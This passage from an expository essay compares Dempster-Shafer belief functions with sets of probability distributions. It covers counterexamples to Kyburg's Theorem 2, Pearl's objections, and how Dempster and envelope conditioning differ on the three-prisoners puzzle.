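The examples so far all violate the inequality for two events. Black gives an example from Dempster's 1967 paper that satisfies that inequality but violates the one for three events. Suppose exactly one of three events, 1, 2 and 3, will occur, and all we know is that none has a probability above 0.5. Black compares this to rolling a die whose opposite faces sum to seven, where event 1 is a roll of one or six, event 2 is a roll of two or five, and event 3 is a roll of three or four.

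Each event can have probability 0, since the other two can each have probability 0.5. Each pair of events has probability at least 0.5, because the third event has at most 0.5.

| Set | Lowest probability | Recovered mass |
|---|---|---|
| each single event | 0 | 0 |
| each pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | −0.5 |

The three pairs would need a total mass of 1.5, so the full set gets −0.5.

Yet no two sets violate the inequality. The tightest case is two overlapping pairs, such as {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Their union is the whole frame and their intersection is the single event 2, so the inequality requires 1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 − 0, which holds with equality. The inequality fails only when all three pairs are taken together. Their union has a lowest probability of 1, their pairwise intersections are single events with lowest probability 0, and no event belongs to all three, so the inequality would require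 1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Functions that pass the test for two events therefore form a wider class than belief functions. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) studies this class and lists belief functions as a special case.

### The error in Kyburg's Theorem 2

Kyburg proved that every belief function gives the bounds of a credal set. The technical-report version of the same paper also contains a partial converse, Theorem 2, which the three-event example refutes. The theorem states that if a credal set is closed and convex, and its lower bounds satisfy the inequality for every two events, then some mass function produces those bounds. The distributions that give each of three events at most 0.5 form a closed convex set whose lower bounds satisfy the inequality for every two events, but the only candidate mass function has a negative entry.

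Kyburg knew that belief functions must satisfy the inequality for any number of events, and he tried to derive the longer inequalities from the one for two. Write low(A) for the lowest probability of A. For three events, the argument begins correctly by applying the two-event inequality to "A or B" and C:

low(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ low(A ∪ B) + low(C) − low((A ∪ B) ∩ C)

The last term is the lowest probability of "A and C, or B and C". The proof replaces it with low(A ∩ C) + low(B ∩ C) − low(A ∩ B ∩ C). But the two-event inequality shows only that this replacement is no larger than the original term, so subtracting it instead can make the right-hand side larger. The new inequality therefore does not follow from the old one.

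In the die example, let A, B and C be the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Since (A ∪ B) ∩ C is C, the correct inequality is 1 ≥ 1 + 0.5 − 0.5. The mistaken replacement subtracts 0 instead of 0.5, which gives the false inequality 1 ≥ 1.5.

The error does not affect the result for which people usually cite Kyburg. Kyburg published the paper in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987, and the first of its four main results was that closed convex sets include belief functions "as a proper special case". Proving this takes only the theorem that every belief function has a credal set and one example of a credal set without a belief function, such as the one for the coins from the bag. An *Addendum to "Bayesian and non-Bayesian evidential updating"* followed in 1988. Black, who cites a 1986 version of Kyburg's work, gives the correct condition, which requires the inequality to hold for every number of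 events.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013), a later paper from a 1992 conference, contains another counterexample to Theorem 2, though it uses the example to show that convex sets can represent more than belief functions can. The example, which the paper credits to Weichselberger and Pohlmann, has four outcomes, each with a probability between 0.15 and 0.40. The lowest probability is 0.15 for each outcome, 0.30 for each pair and 0.60 for each set of three. These values satisfy the inequality for every two events. But the recovered masses are 0.15 on each outcome, 0 on each pair and 0.15 on each set of three, which already sum to 1.2, so the whole frame would need a mass of −0.2.

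Anyone who checks a set of bounds two events at a time may therefore accept bounds that no evidence could generate in Shafer's theory.

### Pearl's cases of ordinary partial knowledge

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, argues that the problem is much more general than examples that may look contrived, such as coins with chances in a stated interval or a bag with known contents. He thinks belief functions can represent only "rather rare" states of partial knowledge, which exclude what people commonly know. He starts with the three-event example, but concedes that such knowledge is unnatural because people can seldom give such precise bounds. His other examples need only a few ordinary probabilities.

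In one example, two events E and F each have probability 0.5, and we know nothing about how they depend on each other. We might, for instance, know how often each of two machines breaks down but not how often they break down together. Any one of the four joint outcomes can have probability 0. For example, "both occur" has probability 0 if F occurs exactly when E does not. A belief function that expresses these intervals must therefore put no mass on any single outcome.

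But E, not-E, F and not-F each have a probability of exactly 0.5 and consist of two outcomes. Because the single outcomes have no mass, each of these pairs needs a mass of 0.5, and these four masses sum to 2.

Assuming independence does not remove the problem. Pearl considers an event E with probability 0.5 and an independent event F whose probability is entirely unknown. Belief functions are supposed to handle such total ignorance well, but independence fixes some probabilities that involve F. Whatever the probability of F, E and F agree (both occur or neither does) with probability 0.5 and differ with probability 0.5. Any single joint outcome can still have probability 0, so "E", "not E", "E and F agree" and "E and F differ" again need a mass of 0.5 each.

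Pearl attaches most weight to conditional probabilities without priors. An expert may know how often a symptom accompanies a disease but have no idea how common the disease is among the people who will use the system. Suppose the symptom appears in 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. If the proportion d with the disease can be anything from 0 to 1, each combination of symptom and disease can have probability 0. Four pairs of combinations cannot:

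| Event | Probability | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| symptom | 0.9d + 0.2(1 − d) | 0.2 |
| no symptom | 0.1d + 0.8(1 − d) | 0.1 |
| symptom and disease both present or both absent | 0.9d + 0.8(1 − d) | 0.8 |
| one present without the other | 0.1d + 0.2(1 − d) | 0.1 |

As before, all of this belief has to come from masses on the pairs, which sum to 1.2. Pearl states the case more generally, for a conditional probability p without the disease and q with it, where 1 − q ≤ p ≤ q < 1. The four masses then sum to 3 − 2q, which is always more than 1.

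Pearl calls this last case a major shortcoming, because he regards conditional information as the basic building block of human knowledge. He adds that filling in the priors may not permanently solve the problem. If knowledge is hierarchical, a missing conditional probability at one level leaves an unknown prior at the next, where the problem can recur. He also knew of no practical way to tell in advance whether a body of partial knowledge can be expressed by a belief function, because applying the inequality requires listing every bound the knowledge implies.

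### How much the missing cases matter

These examples refute the claim that every credal set gives a belief function, so the two theories are not strictly equivalent. They do not affect the theorem in the other direction, so someone who uses belief functions can accept all the examples. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision methods for the theory, states that not all lower bounds of sets of distributions are belief functions. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* likewise calls lower probabilities strictly more expressive than belief functions.

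Being less expressive is not necessarily a fault. In his 1992 reply to Pearl, Shafer wrote that greater generality "is not always needed" and always makes computation harder. He was comparing probability bounds with the still more general sets of distributions behind them, but his defence applies equally well when belief functions are compared with probability bounds. Few people would reject ordinary probability distributions for being a special case of belief functions.

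The computational half of the defence is weaker than it looks. Kyburg's count showed that mass functions are computationally demanding. He conceded that intervals can be just as demanding, but a credal set can have a short description. Pearl's example of two events with unknown dependence takes two numbers to specify. Its constraints are linear, and for such cases Kyburg and Pittarelli point to linear programming methods for revising the set and finding which actions it permits. Destercke observes that the inequality for two events already makes the bounds on expected values much easier to compute. Much of the benefit of restricting the bounds is therefore available without requiring them to be belief functions.

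One could also reply that an approximation is good enough. We can always find a belief function whose intervals contain the true ones, since the belief function for total ignorance does, though some information is lost. The loss can be small. For Black's two coins, combining the belief functions for the single flips by Dempster's rule gives the right lower bound for every event except "the flips agree", whose bound drops from 0.5 to 0.25. *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (2018) shows how to find the closest approximation of this kind by linear programming, but its approximations only have to satisfy the inequality for two events. Dempster's three-event example already satisfies it, so the method would leave its bounds unchanged. The best belief function that treats the three events alike puts 1/3 on each pair, which raises the upper bound on each event from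 1/2 to 2/3.

Approximating Pearl's two-event example with a belief function loses more information. Putting a mass of 0.25 on each of E, not-E, F and not-F gives a valid approximation, but it only bounds the probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75, when we knew it was exactly 0.5. We can keep E exact by putting 0.5 on E and 0.5 on not-E, but then F has belief 0 and plausibility 1, as if we knew nothing about it. We can keep both exact by assuming that E and F are independent, which we did not know. Pearl said he was less concerned with numerical precision than with whether a belief function could capture what the person supplying the knowledge meant, and each of these options changes that meaning.

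Shafer's more substantial answer was that bounds on probabilities are less natural and less common than Pearl suggested. The obvious way to learn about an unknown frequency is to take a sample, and a sample yields estimates and confidence intervals rather than a set of distributions certain to contain the truth. Even an accurate frequency may come from the wrong group of cases. In Shafer's example, Pearl may learn little from the burglary rate in Los Angeles about whether someone is burgling his house on a particular sunny afternoon.

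This is a fair point about Black's coins, whose chances are said to lie in an interval without any reason given. It is much less persuasive about the symptom and the disease, where the expert has two ordinary frequencies and lacks a third. The intervals that belief functions can't express don't matter to someone who starts with a witness or a coded message, because they have masses from the outset and never need to match given bounds. But someone who starts with statistics will often meet such intervals, and in that narrower setting Pearl has the stronger argument.

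## Different sets of probabilities behind the same belief function

Even when the bounds of a credal set form a belief function, they may omit information about the set. Black shows this by comparing a one-coin experiment with a mixture experiment. In the one-coin experiment, someone twice flips a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.5 and 1. In the mixture experiment, someone flips either a fair coin or a two-headed coin twice, and we do not know how often they choose each coin.

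Let θ be the single coin's chance of heads and γ the proportion of the time that the person in the mixture experiment chooses the two-headed coin.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | θ² | θ(1 − θ) | θ(1 − θ) | (1 − θ)² |
| Mixture | (1 + 3γ)/4 | (1 − γ)/4 | (1 − γ)/4 | (1 − γ)/4 |
| One coin, θ = 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Mixture, γ = 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

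The mixture always makes HT, TH and TT equally probable, because the fair coin produces them equally often and the two-headed coin never produces them. A single coin that favours heads but sometimes lands tails makes TT less probable than HT. The experiments share only two distributions, one for a fair coin and one for a coin that always lands heads.

This difference does not affect the bounds, because between them the two shared distributions give every event its lowest probability. The mixture therefore has the same masses as the one-coin experiment, 0.25 on HH and 0.25 on each of the pairs {HH, HT}, {HH, TH} and {HH, TT}, and every event has the same belief and plausibility in both.

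### A line, a curve and a cube

The probabilities of HT, TH and TT determine the whole distribution, since the probability of HH is 1 minus their sum. We can therefore use these three numbers as the coordinates of a point that represents the distribution. Black uses a tetrahedron for the same purpose, but the shapes are easier to describe in these coordinates.

The mixture distributions form a straight line from (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), where the coin is always fair, to (0, 0, 0), where it always has two heads. The one-coin distributions form a curve between the same two points. Adding every weighted average of the points on the curve makes the one-coin set convex and fills the flat region between the curve and the line. The line is one edge of this region, so the convex set for the mixture is part of the convex set for the single coin.

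The largest set with these bounds contains every distribution that results from dividing the masses. HH keeps its own 0.25. HT can receive anything from 0 to 0.25 from the pair {HH, HT}, and the other two pairs can contribute amounts in the same range to TH and TT. The three amounts vary independently, so the set is a cube with sides of 0.25. Its extreme points are the eight corners, where the whole mass of each pair goes to one of its two members.

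| Outcomes that receive the mass of their pair | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HT | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| TH | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TT | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| HT and TH | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| HT and TT | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| TH and TT | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HT, TH and TT | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top row is the two-headed coin and the bottom row is the fair coin. These are opposite corners of a cube, and the mixtures of the two coins lie on the diagonal between them. Black lists only three of the other six corners, those where HH has probability 0.75. The three where HH has probability 0.5 satisfy the same bounds, so they also belong to the set.

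Most points in the cube are probability distributions that neither experiment could produce. For example, one corner gives HH, HT, TH and TT probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Each flip then lands heads 75% of the time, but the two never both land tails. Independent flips with that chance of heads would both land tails 6.25% of the time. In the mixture, TT would be as probable as HT.

Only two of the corners determine the bounds. The fair-coin corner is the only point in the cube where the probability of HH is as low as 0.25, and the two-headed corner is the only one where "at least one tail" has probability 0. Any closed set inside the cube that contains both corners therefore has the same belief function, whatever its shape. Even the set containing only these two distributions is enough. That set would suit someone who knew that the person always uses the same coin, either fair or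 two-headed, but did not know which.

### A bet on two flips

Black argues that the lost information can change decisions. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule for choosing between options when there are several probability distributions. Each distribution gives an option an expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under Levi's rule, an option is E-admissible if at least one distribution in the credal set gives it an expected utility at least as high as that of every other available option. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) calls the rule "often favoured".

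Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, illustrates the rule with two gambles on which of two hypotheses is true. One gamble wins $55 if the first hypothesis is true and loses $45 if the second is, and the other does the reverse. The third option is to decline both and receive nothing. The chance of the first hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1. At least one gamble has a positive expected value whatever that chance is, so declining both is not E-admissible. But if only one gamble is offered, declining is E-admissible, because the gamble has a negative expected value under some of the distributions.

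Levi justifies the rule by arguing that someone who cannot settle on one distribution may use any they have not ruled out, but should not choose an option that is best under none of them. A rival rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution. It permits declining both gambles in Levi's example, since neither gamble is better than declining both under every distribution. The two rules always give the same result when there are only two options, as in Black's case, where the options are to accept a bet or receive nothing.

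The payoffs below are reconstructed from Black's formula for the bet's expected value in the mixture and his condition for the bet to be worth taking with a single coin. Here e is a small positive number.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −e | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the mixture, HT, TH and TT are equally probable, so their payoffs cancel out. This leaves only the loss on HH, and the expected value is −e(1 + 3γ)/4, which is negative for every γ. With a single coin, the expected value is

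−eθ² + 2θ(1 − θ) − 2(1 − θ)²

When the chance of heads is 2/3, this equals (2 − 4e)/9, which is positive if e is less than 0.5. If e is 0.5 or more, the bet is not profitable on average, whatever the chance of heads.

For e = 0.1, the bet's expected value is about 0.18 when the single coin's chance of heads is 2/3, and it is positive whenever that chance is between about 0.51 and 0.95. The table gives the full range for each set.

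| Set of distributions | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| One coin | −0.10 | 0.195 |
| Largest set with the same bounds | −0.575 | 0.45 |

Under Levi's rule, one should refuse the bet in the mixture experiment but may accept or refuse it in the one-coin experiment. Both experiments have the same belief function, so no procedure that starts from the belief function alone can give both answers.

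The objection does not depend on Levi's rule. A cautious person who instead chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value would refuse this bet in both experiments. But if we reverse all the payoffs, the bet pays 0.1 on HH and 2 on TT and loses 1 on HT or TH. Its expected value is then at least 0.025 in the mixture, but may be as low as −0.195 with a single coin. The cautious person should accept the reversed bet in the mixture and refuse it with the single coin, so the belief function still omits information they need.

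### When two events are equally likely

Fagin and Halpern give a simpler example of the same loss. There are three possible outcomes, a, b and c. We know that a and b are equally probable, perhaps because of a symmetry between them, and that each has a probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

The resulting belief function has a mass of 1/4 on each of {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. It preserves the range from 1/4 to 1/2 for the probabilities of a and b but doesn't require them to be equal. For example, if the mass on {a, c} goes to a and the mass on {b, c} goes to c, then a has probability 1/2 and b has probability 1/4. The largest set of distributions that gives this belief function is a square, and the distributions we started with form one of its diagonals, just as Black's mixture forms a diagonal of his cube.

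Suppose a bet pays 1 if a happens, loses 1 if b happens, and costs 0.1 to enter. Given that a and b are equally probable, its expected value is exactly −0.1, so we should refuse it. If we knew only the belief function, we could say only that the expected value is between −0.35 and 0.15.

A belief function and its plausibilities may be easier to compute with than a whole set of distributions, and Fagin and Halpern think the best representation depends on the application. However, keeping only these bounds after each observation discards information about the set, so the order in which observations arrive can affect the answer.

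The same loss can occur with bounds that do not form a belief function. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers someone who judges that the home team in a football match is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle.

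| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the triangle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Corner of the triangle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Corner of the triangle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Lowest probability** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Highest probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

These bounds are not a belief function, since the mass on the whole frame would have to be −1/12. They also do not preserve the order of the three results, since they allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, although the person judged a win at least as probable as a draw. A bet that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has an expected value of at least 0 under the original judgements, but under the bounds it can be as low as −1/6.

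Black's objection therefore applies to any theory that keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each event. Walley suspects that people overlook the problem because they are used to single distributions, where the probabilities of events determine every expected value. With a set of distributions, the lowest and highest probabilities of events don't determine the lowest and highest expected values.

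Walley's remedy is to record the lowest expected value of every possible bet as well as the lowest probability of every event. These expected values are enough to recover any closed convex set of probabilities. They would distinguish Black's experiments, because the lowest expected value of his reversed bet is 0.025 in the mixture and −0.195 with the single coin.

### Making decisions from the largest set

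Different families of distributions can share the same bounds, and Shafer accepted in 1992 that the bounds specify only the largest of them. But he denied that this makes bounds inadequate for representing evidence. He argued that whether a theory of evidence needs to distinguish between these families depends on how the theory constructs its judgements.

This reply works well for Shafer's own examples. In the example of the coded message about the number of children, the masses come from the chances of the two codes, and there is no smaller set of distributions that we knew about and discarded. Shafer also criticised Levi's theory for giving no guidance on how to represent evidence, since it lets people adopt whatever beliefs they want. Some philosophers still defend belief functions over sets of probabilities. Nicholas Smith's *Respecting evidence* (2022) proposes belief functions as a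 model of how degrees of belief should respect the available evidence.

Black, however, went beyond the conclusion that some information is missing and wrote that Dempster-Shafer theory "cannot coherently use a decision theoretic extension based on expected utility arguments". His example does not establish this, because one can always use the largest set of probabilities, which the belief function determines uniquely. For Black's coins, that set is the whole cube in both experiments. Levi's rule then permits both accepting and refusing the bet, and gives the same answer whenever the belief function is the same.

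We can find the lowest expected value over the cube without searching its corners, by multiplying the mass on each set by the worst payoff in that set and adding the results. For the original bet with e = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (−0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 2) = −0.575. Using the best payoff in each set instead gives the highest expected value, 0.25 × (−0.1 + 1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.45. These calculations use only the masses, so there is no ambiguity about which credal set to use.

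The policy is consistent, but it can lead to poor decisions when someone knows more than the belief function records. In the mixture experiment, it permits a bet that this person knows will lose money on average. If they use the cautious rule, they will also turn down the reversed bet because its lowest expected value in the cube is −0.45, even though they know it will make money on average.

Under Levi's rule, using the largest set of distributions can leave a person with more options than their evidence justifies, which Kyburg and Pittarelli call unnecessary indecisiveness. But as they point out, enlarging a set never makes an admissible option inadmissible, because any distribution that made the option best is still in the set.

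They also show that adding averages to a set to make it convex, as Levi's theory requires, can do some of the damage before anyone reduces the set to bounds. One of their examples has two distributions and three actions. Under one distribution, the third action beats the second by 4.375 to 3.5625. Under the other, the first action beats the second by 3.125 to 2.9375. The second action is therefore not admissible given only these two distributions, but it becomes admissible once we include their average, under which it is the best of the three. Recording the lowest expected value of every bet would not prevent this, because adding the averages does not change any of these values.

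Averaging can also lead someone to lose money when it destroys independence. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider a person who knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. For two tosses, this person averages the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5, getting probabilities of 0.13 for HH and 0.17 for HT. The person therefore considers it fair to buy a ticket that pays $100 on HH for $13 and to sell a ticket that pays $150 on HT for $25.50.

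If the true chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit from the two trades together is

−250p² + 150p − 12.50

dollars. This is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive everywhere between, reaching $10 when p is 0.3. The person loses money on average at every chance of heads they consider possible except the two extremes, where they break even. The averaged distribution makes the trades look fair only because its tosses are not independent.

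Since the largest set is always convex, anyone who uses a belief function for this coin is exposed to the same trades. The same is true of anyone who follows Levi in requiring convex sets, even if they don't use belief functions. The person knew that the tosses were independent, but to benefit from that knowledge they would have to keep it alongside the bounds and check each bet against it.

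## Learning that an event has occurred

Suppose someone whose beliefs are represented by a belief function learns for certain that an event B has occurred. If belief and plausibility are bounds on a probability, an obvious way to revise them is envelope conditioning, which conditions every distribution in the credal set on B by Bayes' rule and takes the lowest and highest results as the new bounds. Dempster conditioning, the method used in the theory of belief functions, often gives a different result. It uses Dempster's rule to combine the original belief function with one that puts all its mass on B.

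They disagree in the diagnostic example, which has masses of 0.5 on flu, 0.2 on allergy and 0.3 on {flu, cold}. Suppose a test rules out flu, so that B is {cold, allergy}. Dempster conditioning deletes flu from every set. This leaves the flu set empty, so its 0.5 is discarded, while {flu, cold} shrinks to cold and allergy stays the same. Rescaling the remaining 0.3 and 0.2 to sum to 1 gives cold a belief and plausibility of both 0.6. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare Dempster conditioning to using a cookie cutter in the shape of B.

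With envelope conditioning, the result depends on how the 0.3 was divided between cold and flu before the test. If all of it belonged to cold, cold has probability 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 after the test. If all of it belonged to flu, which the test ruled out, cold has probability 0. The new interval for cold is therefore 0 to 0.6.

Either answer can be right, depending on what the 0.3 represents. If it is the share of past patients recorded only as having "flu or cold", the wide interval is correct, because the test excludes an unknown number of them. If it is the chance that a garbled message from a colleague means "flu or cold", 0.6 is correct, because a message with that meaning implies a cold once we know the patient does not have flu.

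### The two formulas

Dempster conditioning on B gives

new Pl(A) = Pl(A and B) ÷ Pl(B)

new Bel(A) = [Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)] ÷ [1 − Bel(not-B)]

Envelope conditioning on B gives

new Bel(A) = Bel(A and B) ÷ [Bel(A and B) + Pl(B and not-A)]

new Pl(A) = Pl(A and B) ÷ [Pl(A and B) + Bel(B and not-A)]

The envelope formulas work because the conditional probability of A is P(A and B) ÷ [P(A and B) + P(B and not-A)]. This is lowest when P(A and B) is as small as possible and P(B and not-A) is as large as possible. One distribution can achieve both. It assigns the mass of every set that overlaps "B and not-A" to members in that overlap, and the mass of every other set that is not wholly inside "A and B" to a member outside B.

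Fagin and Halpern apply their formulas only when Bel(B) is above 0, so that every distribution in the set gives B a positive probability. Their main technical result is that envelope conditioning always turns a belief function into another belief function. This is not obvious, since the lower bounds of a set of distributions need not be a belief function. Several authors had already found the formulas independently. One version appears in Dempster's 1967 paper, though Fagin and Halpern describe it as "lost in a welter of notation" there.

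### Why Dempster's interval is never wider

In the diagnostic example, Dempster's answer of 0.6 lies at one end of the envelope interval. Kyburg proved, as his Theorem 3, that Dempster's interval always lies inside the envelope interval:

lowest P(A given B) ≤ Dempster's Bel(A) ≤ Dempster's Pl(A) ≤ highest P(A given B)

To prove this, let R be a distribution in the credal set that gives "A and B" its highest probability, Pl(A and B). Conditioning R on B gives A a probability of Pl(A and B) ÷ R(B). Since R(B) is at most Pl(B), this is at least Pl(A and B) ÷ Pl(B), which is Dempster's plausibility for A given B. So the highest conditional probability of A is never below Dempster's plausibility. Applying the same argument to not-A shows that the lowest conditional probability of A is never above Dempster's belief.

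The two intervals can differ only if some set with mass lies partly inside B and partly outside it, as {flu, cold} does, because otherwise B has a single known probability. Kyburg also showed that the inequality holds when the new evidence is uncertain.

A narrower interval can make a decision easier. Kyburg, like Levi, permitted an action if it is best under at least one distribution, so Dempster conditioning may leave one permitted action where envelope conditioning leaves several. He questioned whether this was a real gain. He suggested that if the evidence permits several actions, narrowing the choice further might be the job of a decision rule rather than an updating rule.

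### The three prisoners

The standard test case is an old probability puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis used to criticize Dempster's rule in a 1978 review of Shafer's book. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and the one to be spared was chosen at random. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that at least one of them must die, so he would learn nothing about his own fate from the name. The jailer agrees and truthfully says that b will be executed. Prisoner a is pleased, because only he or c can now be spared, and his chance of survival seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

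Fagin and Halpern describe each possible outcome by who is spared and whom the jailer names. If b is spared, the jailer must name c, and if c is spared, he must name b. If a is spared, he can name either b or c, and he names b with unknown probability α.

| Spared | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

The probability that a is spared, given that the jailer names b, is α/3 divided by α/3 + 1/3, or α/(1 + α). If the jailer chooses evenly (α = 1/2), this is 1/3, and a has learned nothing about himself. If the jailer never names b when he can avoid it (α = 0), naming b means that a is certain to die. If he always names b when he can (α = 1), a's chance is 1/2.

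Since we do not know α, the belief function has a mass of 1/3 on the pair of outcomes in which a is spared and 1/3 on each of the other two outcomes. Dempster conditioning on "the jailer names b" reduces the pair to the outcome in which the jailer names b and discards the outcome in which b is spared. The two remaining outcomes have equal mass, so the belief and plausibility that a is spared are both 1/2. For envelope conditioning, we use the original belief function, in which "a is spared and the jailer names b" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, and "c is spared and the jailer names b" has belief 1/3 and plausibility 1/3. The lower bound on the probability that a is spared is then 0 ÷ (0 + 1/3) = 0, and the upper bound is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

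The table also includes the geometric rule, which Suppes and Zanotti proposed as an alternative to Dempster's rule. The geometric rule keeps only the sets that lie wholly inside B.

| Probability that a is spared | Before | Jailer names b | Jailer names c |
|---|---|---|---|
| If α were known | 1/3 | α/(1 + α) | (1 − α)/(2 − α) |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Envelope conditioning | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
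| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl calls the result of Dempster conditioning "the mystery of the vanished interval". Any probability from 0 to 1/2 is consistent with what prisoner a knows, but the rule gives the single value 1/2, as if he had precise information about the jailer. On the interval reading this is an error, because the new belief of 1/2 is not a lower bound on the conditional probability, which is 1/3 if the jailer chooses evenly.

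### Where the one half comes from

Fagin and Halpern explain the 1/2 by slightly changing their story of the agent who picks a block of outcomes and then an outcome within it. In the changed story, the agent always picks an outcome in B if the block contains one. Conditioning every distribution that fits this process gives exactly Dempster's bounds. In the puzzle, this means that the jailer names b whenever he can, so α is 1 and a's chance is 1/2. Fagin and Halpern call this a "somewhat unnatural updating process", since nobody told a that the jailer behaves this way.

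The same assumption can be stated in terms of likelihood. The jailer names b with probability (1 + α)/3, which is highest when α is 1. In general, Dempster conditioning keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest possible probability, and conditions those. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, show that this holds for every belief function, and more generally for bounds that satisfy the inequality for two events. They note that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in papers from 1993 and 1994, called Dempster's rule "maximum likelihood update". The geometric rule instead keeps the distributions that made the event least probable.

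Maximum likelihood is a respectable method in statistics, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this use of it from axioms about rational choice. But *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* also gives axioms for envelope conditioning, so an axiomatic basis alone does not decide between the two rules. Augustin and Schollmeyer worry that Dempster conditioning overfits, because it relies entirely on one end of the range of probabilities for B. In the puzzle, the rule excludes every value of α below 1 on weak evidence, a single answer from the jailer that is only twice as probable if α is 1 as it is if α is 0.

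The assumption also depends on which prisoner the jailer names. If he names c, Dempster conditioning gives 1/2, which amounts to assuming that he names c whenever he can (α = 0). Gong and Meng point out that no jailer can have both this habit and the habit of naming b whenever he can.

### Pearl's sandwich principle

Prisoner a knows before he asks that the jailer will name either b or c. If either answer would raise his belief to 1/2, it is hard to see why it should be 1/3 now. Pearl generalized this complaint into what he calls the sandwich principle. If assuming B gives one degree of belief in a proposition and assuming not-B gives another, the degree of belief without either assumption should lie between them.

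Mary has made either a ham sandwich or a turkey sandwich, and promises to pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and says "ham" for heads and "turkey" for tails. Mary offers to tell Paul which sandwich she made. Paul is not interested, because he has a 50% chance of winning either way. Mary replies that he should consider the chance that the evidence guarantees a win. This chance is now zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If she told him, the chance would rise to 50%.

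The belief function assigns a mass of 0.5 to "Peter says ham" and 0.5 to "Peter says turkey". Each set includes both possible sandwiches, so belief in a win is 0 and its plausibility is 1. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, each set shrinks to one outcome, a win for heads and a loss for tails, and the belief and plausibility of a win both become 1/2. They also both become 1/2 if he learns that it is turkey.

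Dempster's rule discards nothing here, so rescaling cannot cause the result. Pearl attributes it to the nature of belief, which he interprets as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition. The evidence may not prove that Paul wins, even though it would half the time if we added the premise "the sandwich is ham", and also half the time if we instead added "the sandwich is turkey".

Part of the trouble, however, is that the belief function omits something Paul knows. Peter's coin has nothing to do with the sandwich, so the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever Mary made. This is Pearl's earlier case of an event with probability 0.5 and an independent event of unknown probability, which no belief function can express. Dempster conditioning gives the right answer once the sandwich is known, and the belief of 0 beforehand is the number that misleads. Envelope conditioning would not produce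 the jump, but only because it would leave the probability of winning anywhere from 0 to 1 after Paul learned what the sandwich was. (Strictly, Fagin and Halpern's definition does not apply, since "ham" has belief 0, but Gong and Meng use the formulas in a similar case by leaving out the distributions that give B probability 0.)

Pearl cares about the principle because it affects how people act. In his version of the prisoners' story, 1/3 is the chance that prisoner a is the one found guilty. A prisoner willing to wait at 1/3 might decide to attempt an escape at 1/2. If he would do so whatever the jailer answered, he could make the same decision without asking, or by merely imagining that he had asked. Pearl warns that such a person would waste resources on useless sources of information and lose money to anyone who sold them.

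### The two halves of the principle

Fagin and Halpern claim that their rule avoids this problem. Shafer disagreed, as did Nic Wilson, whose *How much do you believe?* (1992) argues that a measure of belief need not obey the sandwich principle. Shafer endorsed Wilson's observation that conditioning sets of distributions violates it too. Both sides are right, because the principle makes two separate demands:

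- Lower half: Bel(A) is at least the smaller of the two conditional beliefs.
- Upper half: Bel(A) is at most the larger of the two conditional beliefs.

Pearl requires both halves in words, but his formula covers only the lower half, which Fagin and Halpern prove. Suppose envelope conditioning gives A a belief of at least t both after B and after not-B. Then every distribution in the credal set gives A a conditional probability of at least t in either case. The unconditional probability of A is a weighted average of these two conditional probabilities, so it is also at least t. Since this is true of every distribution, it is true of their lower bound, Bel(A).

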